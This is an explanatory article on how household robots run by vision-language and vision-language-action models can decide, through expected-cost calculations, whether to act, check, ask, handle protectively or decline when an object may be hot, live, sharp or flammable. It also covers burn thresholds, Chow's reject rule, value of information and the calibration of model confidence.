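# How robots should act when they cannot tell whether something is hot, live, sharp or flammable

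## What physical hazards can a robot fail to see, and what can it do about them?

Robots that work in homes, kitchens and workshops have to handle things whose dangerous properties a camera does not show. Suppose someone asks a household robot to hand over a frying pan from a hob that is now off. The camera image can be the same whether the pan has stood there since yesterday or was used to cook eggs two minutes ago. If it was just used, the person who takes it gets burnt.

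The temperature of that pan is a *hidden property*, a physical property that matters for safety but that the robot can't determine from its current observations. Whether a property is hidden depends on the robot and the moment as much as on the object. A robot with an infrared thermometer, or one whose camera recorded the cooking, has more evidence about the same pan's temperature. Hidden properties are a case of *partial observability*, in which an agent's observations don't reveal everything its decision depends on. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists partial observability among five constraints that an AI agent meets when it moves from operating a computer to operating a robot. On a computer, the agent can usually get a program's state from the program itself, but a robot in a kitchen has no equivalent source.

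### What the robot's model takes in

Most robots in use today are built for a single purpose, as Rachman, Lemon and Brady note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026). Someone who installs an arm to spray-paint cars knows in advance what it will touch. General-purpose AI models have now begun to run robots too, and these robots can encounter any object in a household.

Two kinds of model often control robots. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. To control a robot, it can write a plan (go to the hob, grasp the handle, turn to the person) or call the software tools that carry out each movement. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements directly. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a VLA as a function that takes recent observations and an instruction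 and returns a short sequence of future actions.

The difference in output matters when a property is hidden, because a VLM can output text that expresses doubt, which a person or another program can read. A basic VLA outputs only movements, so a question about the pan has to come from another part of the system. Some designs combine the two, with a VLM as the planner and a VLA as one of the tools it calls.

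Neither kind normally receives temperature readings. In the survey's table of ten representative robot policies, all ten take colour camera images, seven also take readings of the robot's own posture, two take force or touch readings, and one takes sound. The table has no column for temperature or voltage. Extra cameras would not fill the gap, because a new viewpoint can reveal objects hidden behind others but, according to the survey, not a material's internal properties.

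### Heat, voltage, sharp edges and flammable things

An object's sharpness and flammability mostly last, so a robot can record that the bread knife is sharp and rely on that next week. Heat and voltage are temporary, so a record of either can be wrong by the time the robot uses it.

A pan that would burn someone at noon is harmless by one o'clock, unless somebody turns the hob back on. Chen and colleagues propose that an agent record how recent each of its beliefs is, along with the belief's confidence and origin. Beliefs about temperature seem to need a record of recency as much as any. A robot that sees the hob's knob turned off can infer that the pan has stopped gaining heat, but not how much heat is left.

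There is also no single temperature at which a surface becomes too hot to touch. The *burn threshold* is the surface temperature at which a contact of a given length begins to injure skin. The international standard, ISO 13732-1, *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2006), covers contacts of half a second or longer. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a European guide based on that standard, gives exact thresholds for contacts of a minute or more but only ranges for shorter ones, because the force of the touch and the moisture of the skin affect the threshold. The one-second figures below therefore come from an older European standard, EN 13202, as Arora, Medora and Pinnangudi list them in *Accessible Hot Surfaces & Burn Hazards* (2010).

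| Surface | 1 second | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | 65 °C | 51 °C | 48 °C |
| Glass, ceramic, stone | 80 °C | 56 °C | 48 °C |
| Plastic | 85 °C | 60 °C | 48 °C |
| Wood | 110 °C | 60 °C | 48 °C |

Metal burns at lower temperatures because it delivers its heat to the skin faster. The quantity behind this is *thermal inertia*, the product of a material's density, its conductivity and its heat capacity. When a surface at temperature T₁ meets a finger at T₂, heat-flow theory puts the temperature at the point of contact at

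T₁ − (T₁ − T₂) / (1 + √(λ₁/λ₂)),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the thermal inertias of the surface and the skin. CENELEC lists 163 for steel, 2.3 for skin and 0.23 for wood, all in the same units. Take a finger at 33 °C and a handle at 80 °C. With a steel handle the contact temperature comes out at about 75 °C, and with a wooden one at about 44 °C. The figure for wood is rough, since calculations of this kind drift away from measurements for very poor conductors, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

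Whether a hot surface burns someone depends as much on how long they touch it as on what it is made of. A bare metal handle at 60 °C is below the burn threshold for a one-second touch but above the threshold for four seconds, which is 58 °C in the older standard. Someone can tap the handle without harm but get burnt carrying the pan to the table. The risk also depends on the person. CENELEC's guide assumes that an adult who touches a hot surface by accident lets go within a second, but that a child under two may stay in contact for fifteen seconds because the reflex is not yet fast enough. So even with an exact temperature reading, the robot would still have to work out who is going to take the pan, by which part, and for how long.

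A live wire looks the same as a dead one. A robot also can't infer from elapsed time that a wire is safe, because somebody can turn the power on instantly from another room. A plug, circuit breaker or indicator lamp can offer clues, but each can mislead. The breaker may control a different circuit from the one the wire belongs to, and a capacitor can hold its charge after the device is unplugged. Harm comes from current flowing through a body or a component, so the danger also depends on what else the person is touching, which may be outside the camera's view.

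Sharpness is the easiest of the four hazards for a camera to detect because it depends on shape. A camera misses a sharp edge mainly when something covers it, as with a knife under the suds in a sink, a blade in a folded towel or broken glass in a bin bag. It can also miss defects too small for the image to resolve, such as a nick in the rim of a tumbler. An edge injures by pressing or sliding against someone, and the robot has a good deal of control over both. A robot that holds a knife safely can still hurt someone by offering it blade first.

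A flammable material is a fire hazard only near something that can ignite it. A rag soaked in white spirit can lie on a workbench all afternoon without incident, but the same rag can start a fire beside a lit burner. A robot therefore needs to identify only the material or the ignition source correctly to prevent a fire. It doesn't need to know whether the clear liquid in an unlabelled bottle is water or solvent if it can keep the bottle well away from anything that could light it. However, the ignition source may also be hard to detect. A motor can spark, and a surface that looks cold may be hot enough to ignite vapour that has spread beyond the bottle.

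### Three ways of not knowing

A robot that hands someone a hot pan as if it were cold may have failed in any of three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A hazardous property such as heat may be impossible to see. If a hot pan and a cold pan produce the same image, no model can tell from the image whether the pan is hot, and a larger model or more training pictures will not change that. Other evidence can help, such as a reading from another sensor, a record of the last half hour, or information from a person who was there. A model may still make a reasonable estimate from what it knows about pans in general, for instance that pans on hobs around dinner time are often hot, but this does not establish whether a particular pan is hot.

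Sometimes the evidence of a hazard is in the image, but the model misinterprets it. It may classify a pan as safe to touch even though steam is rising from it, oil is shimmering in it and a red ring is glowing underneath. It can also miss a warning label on a bottle. These are ordinary errors that better training, a closer look or a sharper camera can reduce.

In the remaining case, the model's plan leaves out the property altogether. Told to hand over a pan, the model plans the grasp, the path and the release without taking temperature into account, even though it might answer correctly if someone asked it whether a pan on a recently used hob could be hot. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that a planner cannot enforce a safety constraint about a hazard that perception missed or attached to the wrong object. Similarly, a rule against handing hot things to people has no effect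 if no step of the plan includes checking whether the thing is hot.

These failures look alike from the outside, since each ends with the robot holding out a hot pan. Ways to tell them apart include checking whether a person could have recognized the hazard from the same image, and whether the model answers differently when asked about it directly. Mistaking one failure for another leads to the wrong fix. Adding a thermometer doesn't help if the planner never uses its readings, and reminding the model to consider heat doesn't reveal the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot or cold.

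### Who gets hurt, and whether anyone can undo it

The harm can fall on a person, on property or on the robot. The most obvious risk from the pan is to people, including those who didn't make the request, such as a child who later reaches up to the table. The pan could also damage a plastic chopping board if the robot sets it down on one. The robot could melt the soft pads of its gripper or, if it touches a live wire, destroy its own electronics.

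These interests can differ. Someone who picks up a pan that is too hot feels the heat and lets go before passing it on. A robot with a metal gripper and no temperature sensor gets no such warning, so it can put a pan that is too hot to hold into someone's bare hand without being damaged itself. Harm can also occur after the robot has finished. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* treats a hazard that remains after a task has nominally succeeded as a separate risk situation, and recommends a safety check at the end of a task as well as during it.

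A robot that brings the wrong pan can put it back, but some mistakes cannot be reversed. With burns, a few degrees or a few more seconds can separate an injury that heals from one that does not. CENELEC traces its thresholds partly to experiments on pig skin, in which Moritz and Henriques found two temperature limits for each length of exposure. Between the two limits the skin is injured but heals, while above the upper limit the injury destroys the full thickness of the skin, and it cannot heal.

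A robot can discover a reversible mistake by making it, and then correct it. If a mistake would be irreversible, the robot has to account for its uncertainty before it moves, so Chen and colleagues make reversibility part of planning from the start. They add that a failed physical action can also remove the means of correcting it, by consuming materials or putting a tool out of reach. Planning for irreversible mistakes is pressing because robots act so often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A household could tolerate that many if they were all as easy to reverse as a misplaced spoon.

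### Five responses

A robot that cannot tell how hot a pan is can do one of five things, each of which takes time, causes trouble or carries risk.

It can *act normally*, handling the pan as if it were cold. This is the right response for most objects most of the time, and it is also what the robot does by default when its model doesn't account for the hazard.

*Protective handling* means doing the task in a way that is safe even if the hazard is present, so the robot does not need to find out whether it is. The robot grips the pan as if it were hot, sets it on a trivet within the person's reach instead of handing it over, and mentions that it may be hot. Before handling a wire, it might switch off the supply. Makers of household products face the same choice. *Petition CP 11-1; Request for Standard for Gas Fireplaces with Glass Fronts* (Little, 2012), a briefing for the US Consumer Product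 Safety Commission, describes an example involving gas fireplaces, whose glass fronts can stay hot after the fire is out. One inventor wanted a visible warning on the glass for as long as it was hot. The committee for the industry's voluntary standard rejected the idea, reasoning that a warning does not stop anyone from touching the glass, and voted to require a protective barrier on fireplaces whose glass exceeds 78 °C. The barrier protects even a toddler who cannot interpret a warning light, and it works whether or not anyone has considered that the glass might be hot.

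To *check* is to gather more evidence before deciding. The robot can look at a pan from another side, consult its record of the past hour, hold a temperature sensor near the pan, or touch it with something that heat will not damage. Some checks are themselves dangerous, such as touching a bare wire.

A robot can *ask* a person a question such as "Was this hob on just now?" The person may know something the robot's sensors cannot measure, but they may also be guessing or be out of the room.

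To *decline* is to leave the action undone and say so. Asking and declining are both forms of *abstention*, which means withholding an action because of uncertainty. A robot that only reports that it cannot tell is also abstaining. Chen and colleagues treat seeking clarification, seeking help and abstaining as legitimate results of planning when no feasible action is available, rather than as breakdowns. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* lists similar responses (continue, reorder the actions, gather information, request confirmation, stop) and cautions that safety does not mean refusing every uncertain request. Declining also leaves the hazard in place. If a robot declines to fetch a hot pan, the pan stays hot on the hob, and the person who wanted it will probably fetch it themselves.

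## How should it choose between acting, checking, asking and declining?

The robot can compare these responses by their *expected cost*, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A burn that costs 200 and has a one-in-ten chance of happening adds 20 to the expected cost of an action. To make the comparison, the robot needs a probability p that the pan is hot, and a cost for everything that can go wrong or take up someone's time. The costs in this example are illustrative:

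| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person gets burnt | 200 |
| The robot declines to hand over the pan | 20 |
| The robot asks a person about the pan | 5 |
| The robot handles the pan protectively | 3 |
| The robot checks the pan with a sensor | 1 |
| The robot hands over a cold pan normally | 0 |

Only the ratios between the penalties matter, since multiplying them all by ten would leave each decision the same. In the example, a person's answers are always right. The sensor misses 5% of hot pans and wrongly flags 20% of cold ones, and the robot can use it only once per pan.

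### Without protective handling

Suppose the robot has no way to protect the person from a hot pan, perhaps because there is nowhere to set it down. Acting normally has a loss of 0 if the pan is cold and 200 if it is hot, so its expected loss is 200p, where p is the probability that the pan is hot. Declining has a loss of 20 at any temperature. Asking has a loss of 5, and if the answer is that the pan is hot, the robot declines, which adds 20. The expected loss of asking is therefore 5 + 20p.

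Checking is harder to evaluate because the robot's next step depends on the sensor reading. The robot asks if the sensor flags the pan and hands the pan over if it doesn't.

| Pan and reading | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, flagged | 0.95p | 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 |
| Hot, missed | 0.05p | 1 + 200 = 201 |
| Cold, flagged | 0.2(1 − p) | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Cold, not flagged | 0.8(1 − p) | 1 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives

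24.7p + 10.05p + 1.2(1 − p) + 0.8(1 − p) = 2 + 32.75p.

The best response changes wherever two of these expected costs are equal:

- Acting and checking cost the same when 200p = 2 + 32.75p, so p = 2/167.25, or about 1.2%.
- Checking and asking cost the same when 2 + 32.75p = 5 + 20p, so p = 3/12.75, or about 23.5%.
- Asking and declining cost the same when 5 + 20p = 20, so p = 15/20, or 75%.

The robot should hand the pan over normally if the probability that it is hot is below about 1.2%, check it first between 1.2% and 23.5%, ask without checking between 23.5% and 75%, and decline above 75%. Checking lets the robot skip the question for most cold pans, but it also misses one hot pan in twenty. As the probability rises, checking avoids fewer questions and misses more hot pans, so asking directly becomes the better choice.

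These thresholds compare four fixed plans, but a robot that combined them could do slightly better. When p is between about 52% and 90%, the best plan is to check, then decline if the sensor flags the pan and ask if it doesn't. Its expected loss is 9 + 12.25p, which is at most 1.8 lower than that of the best fixed plan, so the example keeps to the four simpler plans.

### What one reading does to p

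Suppose one pan in ten is hot in this kitchen at this time of day, so p starts at 10%. Out of 1,000 such pans, 100 are hot, and the sensor flags 95 of them and misses 5. Of the 900 cold pans, it flags 180 and passes 720. Of the 275 flagged pans, 95 are hot, so p rises to 34.5% if the sensor flags a pan. Of the 725 unflagged pans, 5 are hot, so p falls to 0.7% if it doesn't.

This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols gives the probability after a flag as

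0.95p / (0.95p + 0.2(1 − p)).

If the reading leaves a 34.5% chance that the pan is hot, the expected loss is 11.9 for asking, 20 for declining and 69 for handing the pan over, so the robot asks. If the chance is 0.7%, the expected loss is 1.4 for handing the pan over and 5.1 for asking, so the robot hands it over. The check was worth making because its two possible readings lead to different actions.

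The same reading can imply a different risk in another kitchen. If half the pans there were hot, p would still be 5.9% for a pan the sensor didn't flag, which is too high for the robot to hand the pan over without asking.

### With protective handling

Now suppose that the robot can set the pan on a trivet and mention that it may be hot. This costs 3 whether or not the pan is hot, and the example assumes that it always prevents the burn. The robot can also check first and use the trivet only if the sensor flags the pan. The check costs 1. A hot pan adds 10 on average for the burns that the sensor misses (5% of 200) and 2.85 for the trivet (95% of 3), while a cold pan adds 0.6 for unnecessary trivets (20% of 3). The expected cost is

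1 + 12.85p + 0.6(1 − p) = 1.6 + 12.25p.

Acting and checking now have the same expected loss at p = 1.6/187.75, or about 0.85%. Checking and protective handling have the same expected loss at p = 1.4/12.25, or about 11.4%. Above that, the robot should treat the pan as hot without checking. Asking and declining are never the best response, since each carries a loss of more than 3 before any other losses are added.

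| Response | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 160.0 |
| Check, then ask if flagged | 2.2 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| Ask | 5.1 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Decline | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Check, then protect if flagged | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Protect | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A trivet does not always prevent a burn, because someone can ignore the warning and grab the handle. If protective handling failed on a fraction f of hot pans, its expected loss would be 3 + 200fp. Asking and declining would still never be best if f were below 8.5%, or about one hot pan in twelve.

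### Chow's rule

Researchers in pattern recognition worked out decades ago when a classifier should withhold its answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for doing so, which is to reject a case when even the most probable label isn't probable enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels. If a wrong label costs 1 and withholding the label costs c, with c below one half, the classifier should

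- answer "hot" when p is above 1 − c,
- answer "cold" when p is below c,
- withhold the label in between.

With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. The 2020 paper points out that the classifier doesn't need to know p exactly to follow this rule, because it answers at both 88% and 96%. Similarly, without protective handling, the robot asks about the pan at both 30% and 60%, so it gains nothing from working out which is right.

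Chow's two thresholds are symmetrical because both errors cost the same, whereas treating a cold pan as hot is far cheaper than the reverse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses a rule for unequal costs in a program that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. In the pan's terms, the robot should act only if the probability that the pan is cold exceeds

(200 − 25) / ((200 − 25) + (5 − 0)) = 97.2%,

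where 200 and 25 are the costs of acting and asking when the pan is hot, and 0 and 5 are the costs when it is cold. It should decline if that probability is below

(25 − 20) / ((25 − 20) + (20 − 5)) = 25%.

A robot with no sensor hands the pan over when p is below 2.8%, declines when p is above 75%, and asks in between.

Derner's program distinguishes four kinds of instruction: clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, refuses it when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 3/5, and otherwise asks. The unsafe instructions break a stated safety rule, so the hazard is in the text, but the same arithmetic applies when the hazard is a hidden property of an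 object.

### What an answer is worth

Chow's rule puts a fixed cost on withholding an answer, but a robot that checks or asks also learns something. The *value of information* is the amount by which a test or question lowers the expected cost of the decision that follows, before subtracting the cost of the test or question. Derner traces the idea to work that Howard published in 1966, and so do Pathak and Krishna in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026). When the information is certain to be correct, its value is also called the value of clairvoyance. The UBC Wiki explains the value of information as the most that someone betting on a match would pay a fortune teller for the result.

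At p = 10% and without protective handling, a robot that doesn't know a pan's temperature faces an expected loss of 20 whether it acts or declines. If it knew the temperature, it would hand over the cold pans at no loss and decline to hand over the hot ones, for an expected loss of 2. The answer therefore reduces the expected loss by 18, so asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of 5. With protective handling, the expected loss is only 3 without the answer and 0.3 with it. The answer then reduces the expected loss by 2.7, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

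When a trivet is available, information about the pan is always worth less than 3. Its value peaks at 2.96 when p is 1.5%, where a robot with no sensor would do equally well on average by acting or protecting. Even a perfect thermometer would not be worth using if it took longer than fetching the trivet.

Derner derives a general condition for asking. The penalty for asking, plus the expected penalty for what the robot does after the reply, must be lower than the expected penalty for either executing the instruction or refusing it. The condition includes what happens after the reply because a question can lead to harm. The person may insist on an unsafe instruction and the robot may then comply, so Derner's program assigns a higher penalty to asking about an unsafe instruction than to asking about a clear one.

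Pathak and Krishna apply the same reasoning to unreliable answers. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and must either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If d is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10d for acting and 6 − 1.5d for asking, so the robot should ask when d is below about 59%. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6, and if it is 10 the robot should never ask.

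Unreliable answers would also change the decision about the pan. If the person mistook one hot pan in twenty for a cold one, the expected loss from asking would be 5 + 29p, where p is the probability that the pan is hot. Declining would then be better than asking when p is above about 52%, instead of 75%.

### The tiger problem

The pan example allows one check, but a robot can often look again. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) illustrate repeated checking with the *tiger problem*. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

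When the agent has one move left, opening a door that it believes is safe with probability b has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b). This beats the −1 for listening only when b is above 90%. At the start, b is 50% and the expected reward for opening a door is −45. Hearing the tiger on the left once makes the agent 85% sure that the right-hand door is safe, which isn't enough to open it. Hearing it on the left a second time raises this to 97%, which is enough.

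The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a difference of five. At a difference of four it is already 92% sure, which would be enough to act on if this were its last move. But an agent that can keep listening has more to gain from another sound, so it should demand more certainty than it would on its last move.

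A robot checking whether a pan is hot differs from this agent in two ways. Each sound in the tiger problem gives the agent new evidence, while a temperature sensor that misreads shiny steel will probably misread it again. The tiger also stays where it is while the agent listens, but a pan cools while the robot checks it.

The tiger problem is a small example of a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model in which an agent cannot fully observe the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. The number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of steps that even problems with only a few states can be impractical to solve exactly, so researchers often approximate. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) models a navigating robot's requests for help as a POMDP and trains a policy for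 them instead of solving it exactly. During training, the system also learns to predict the outcome if the robot carries on alone and the outcome if a person helps, the two quantities compared in the pan calculation.

### What irreversibility adds

In the tiger problem, the agent continues after meeting the tiger. A burn is harder to undo, and economists have studied how irreversibility affects decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest, two-period version of their argument.

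An owner can develop the land now or leave it. Developed land stays developed, but the owner of undeveloped land can choose again in the second period, after learning how valuable each use is. Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period and B₂ for the uncertain benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land, 0 for undeveloped land, and E for an expected value. The two choices are worth

- develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
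- wait: B₁(0) + E[the larger of B₂(0) and B₂(1)].

An owner who forgets that information will arrive puts too low a value on waiting, namely

- wait without learning: B₁(0) + the larger of E[B₂(0)] and E[B₂(1)].

The difference between the last two lines is the *option value*, also known as quasi-option value. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing beforehand. It can be positive even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, but only if the owner learns something before deciding. Fisher notes that postponing the decision would otherwise gain nothing.

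Handing over the pan is like developing the land, since the robot can do it a minute later but cannot undo a burn. Suppose that p is 5%, there is no trivet, and the person who used the hob will be back in a minute to say whether the pan is hot. Handing the pan over now has an expected loss of 10. Waiting for the answer has an expected loss of 5, made up of 4 for the delay and 1 for the chance that the pan is hot and the robot has to decline. If the robot waited and learned nothing, the total would be 14, because it would still face the expected loss of 10 after the delay.

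The option value is 14 − 5 = 9, but the robot gains only 5 by waiting, since acting at once has an expected loss of 10. Fisher treats these two quantities as equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, from the net value of waiting. The robot should base its decision on the net value. At p = 1%, for instance, the expected loss is 2 from handing the pan over and 4.2 from waiting, so the robot should not wait even though the option value is still positive.

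If the mistake were reversible, such as fetching the wrong pan, the robot would have much less reason to wait. The robot still shouldn't add a penalty for irreversibility to the 200 assigned to a burn, because that number already covers how bad a lasting injury is. An irreversible mistake also removes the chance to choose later with better information, and the calculation accounts for that once it includes waiting as a response.

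Chen and colleagues describe the robot's problem as a choice between acting, observing and asking, and list it among the open challenges for robots that run on multimodal models. They argue that the choice depends on how much time or effort another observation would take, whether it is likely to settle the doubt, how reversible the action is and what happens if the robot is wrong. They give no formula, but the pan calculation includes all four factors. Their three options leave out protective handling, which is better than asking at every value of p in the example.

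### Who decides what a burn costs?

All of this depends on the figure of 200, which no measurement can supply. Derner describes the costs in *CATWAY* as a stated preference, and acknowledges that nobody obtained them from the operators of a real robot. Changing the cost of a burn moves the thresholds for the pan considerably, here with protective handling available:

| Cost of a burn | Act normally below | Treat as hot above |
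|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% | 2.7% |

Without protective handling, the robot starts to decline at 75% however large the penalty for a burn, because asking and declining both avoid the burn. Derner finds the same pattern in *CATWAY*, where raising the penalty for an unsafe action makes the robot ask more often but not refuse more often.

People may find it easier to judge a ratio than a single rating. Rating the harm of a burn at 200 and the inconvenience of a trivet at 3 implies that preventing one burn is worth about 67 unnecessary trivets. People can also count the injuries that a policy allows. If the robot meets 1,000 pans that each have a 0.5% chance of being hot, it will hand them all over normally and burn about five people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must rate a burn above about 340, where the robot would start to check such pans.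 Some people would reject any exchange rate between burns and trivets, and they would need a rule that ignores p.

Derner lets the operator set the costs. In a home, the operator would probably be an adult who finds the trivets annoying, but the person who gets burnt may be a small child, for whom the same pan is more dangerous. The cost of a burn should therefore at least depend on who could touch the pan.

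*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often a classifier may withhold an answer when its users cannot say how bad each kind of error would be. A household could similarly tell the robot to ask no more than twice a day. That rule is easy to state, but the limit would be the same however many dangerous pans there were that day.

### Telling the model the costs

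Once someone has set the penalties, the simplest way to apply them is to write them into the model's prompt and let it decide. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests this on multiple-choice questions by telling language models the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, so if a refusal scores nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 89% sure. According to Derner's summary, stating the penalties improves models' choices, but they remain far from the best policy.

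Derner made a similar comparison with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, a prompt that only asked for a decision resulted in an average penalty of 0.83 per instruction. Including the penalties in the prompt reduced this to 0.57, and calculating the decision from estimated probabilities reduced it to 0.28. Derner had fitted the calculation to 432 labelled examples, which gave it an advantage, and it needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one. On instructions for other robots and settings, the calculation had a significantly lower average penalty than the prompt with penalties in only two of the six model configurations. The comparison used only text, and no robot carried out the decisions.

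Pathak and Krishna got a worse result with six open vision-language models, which are older and smaller than today's leading ones. They raised the stated penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, which should have made every model switch from asking to acting, but none did. Three still asked about every or nearly every failure when the penalty was 10. It therefore seems safer to use the model only to estimate p and let ordinary software do the arithmetic.

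### When p itself is unknown

That estimate may be wrong, but Chow's rule assumes it is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

For the pan, underestimating p is much worse than overestimating it. Suppose the robot can use a trivet and believes that p is 0.5% when it is really 5%. It hands the pan over at an expected loss of 10, when checking would have reduced that to 2.2. If it instead believes that p is 5% when it is really 0.5%, it checks at an expected loss of 1.7, when acting would have had a loss of 1. The first mistake adds about twelve times as much expected loss as the second, so a robot that doubts its estimate should lean towards the higher figure.

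A range for p is often enough for the robot to choose. If p is between 15% and 60%, it should use the trivet, because every value in that range is above the 11.4% threshold. If p is between 2% and 8%, it should check. A range from 5% to 20% crosses the threshold, but the choice matters little there, because the expected loss is between 2.2 and 4.1 for checking and 3 for the trivet. A designer should worry about a range that runs from almost zero to several per cent, because acting normally can go from having the lowest expected loss of any option to having the highest within it.

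*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) examines what an agent must know about an uncertain state, and in what form, to act well. One option it describes is a "safe" action, whose result is guaranteed for every state that fits the observation, even though another action might have done better. Protective handling is close to this. As long as the trivet works, the loss is 3 whatever the pan's temperature, so the robot can choose it without estimating p.

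## How far can a model's confidence about a physical property be trusted?

When protective handling isn't available, the robot needs an estimate of p. If it has no thermometer and no record of the past hour, that estimate comes from a model given an image. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the pans to which it assigns a 10% chance of being hot, 10% are hot. A model can be calibrated even when the image doesn't show whether a pan is hot. If a quarter of the pans on hobs at dinner time are hot, and the image gives no further information, 25% is the right answer.

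### Calibration error

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher groups a model's predictions by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose a model estimates the risk for 250 pans:

| Stated probability | Pans | Hot pans | Actual frequency | Gap |
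|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is

(200/250) × 0.10 + (50/250) × 0.20 = 0.12.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. In this example, 60 of the 250 pans are hot, or 24%. A program that outputs 24% for every pan without looking has a calibration error of zero, but it can't tell hot pans from cold ones. The *Brier score* penalizes this failure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a hot pan and 0 for a cold one, so lower is better. The program scores 0.182. The model does better, at 0.166, despite its calibration error. Correcting the model's two figures to 15% and 60% would lower its score to 0.150.

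The costs from the pan example, leaving out protective handling, give the same ranking. A robot that relies on the program asks about every pan, at an average cost of 9.8. A robot that relies on the model checks the 200 pans and declines to hand over the other 50, at an average cost of 9.5. With the corrected figures, it would ask about those 50 instead, and the average cost would fall to 8.9.

The calibration error also doesn't measure whether a gap changes what the robot does. The model's 5% should have been 15%, but the robot checks the pan at either figure, so the error is harmless. If the estimate of p is 1% when the true value is 10%, the gap is slightly smaller, but 1% is below the 1.2% threshold, so the robot hands the pan over. The expected loss from doing so is 20, not the 2 implied by the estimate, while checking would have had an expected loss of about 5.3.

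### Confident of what?

A robot asked for a pan might be 98% sure that it can hand the pan over and 95% sure that "the pan" means the frying pan rather than the saucepan, but neither figure measures how likely the pan is to be hot. A hot pan is as easy to grip as a cold one, so a test that counts every completed handover as a success would count one that burns somebody.

Most calibration studies in robotics measure confidence that the task will succeed or that the plan is the right one. Researchers also usually use confidence in the plan to decide when a robot should ask a person, for instance by setting thresholds with conformal prediction. But a robot deciding how to handle a pan needs the probability that the pan is hot, and good calibration on the other two questions doesn't ensure good calibration on this one.

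### Confidence that the task will succeed

The most detailed evidence on VLAs comes from *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025). Zollo and Zemel studied VLAs that build each movement from *tokens*, entries in a fixed list, and give every token a probability. OpenVLA, for example, picks one token for each of seven aspects of a movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the model's confidence that the task would succeed. Nobody trained the models to predict success, so the study partly tested whether this shortcut works.

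They ran four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, on suites of ten tasks with 50 starting positions each. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, this made 22 combinations of model and suite, with 500 trials in each. They recorded confidence before the robot's first movement. The calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381:

| Model and suite | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the success rate |
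|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The last column is r(1 − r), the Brier score from always giving the success rate r as the confidence. In all 22 combinations, the model's own confidence has a worse Brier score. The comparison slightly favors the constant, since nobody would know the exact success rate in advance. Still, the models' confidence contains too little information about individual trials to make up for its miscalibration. Zollo and Zemel ran a similar check by replacing every trial's confidence with the average for that model and suite, and the Brier score generally changed little.

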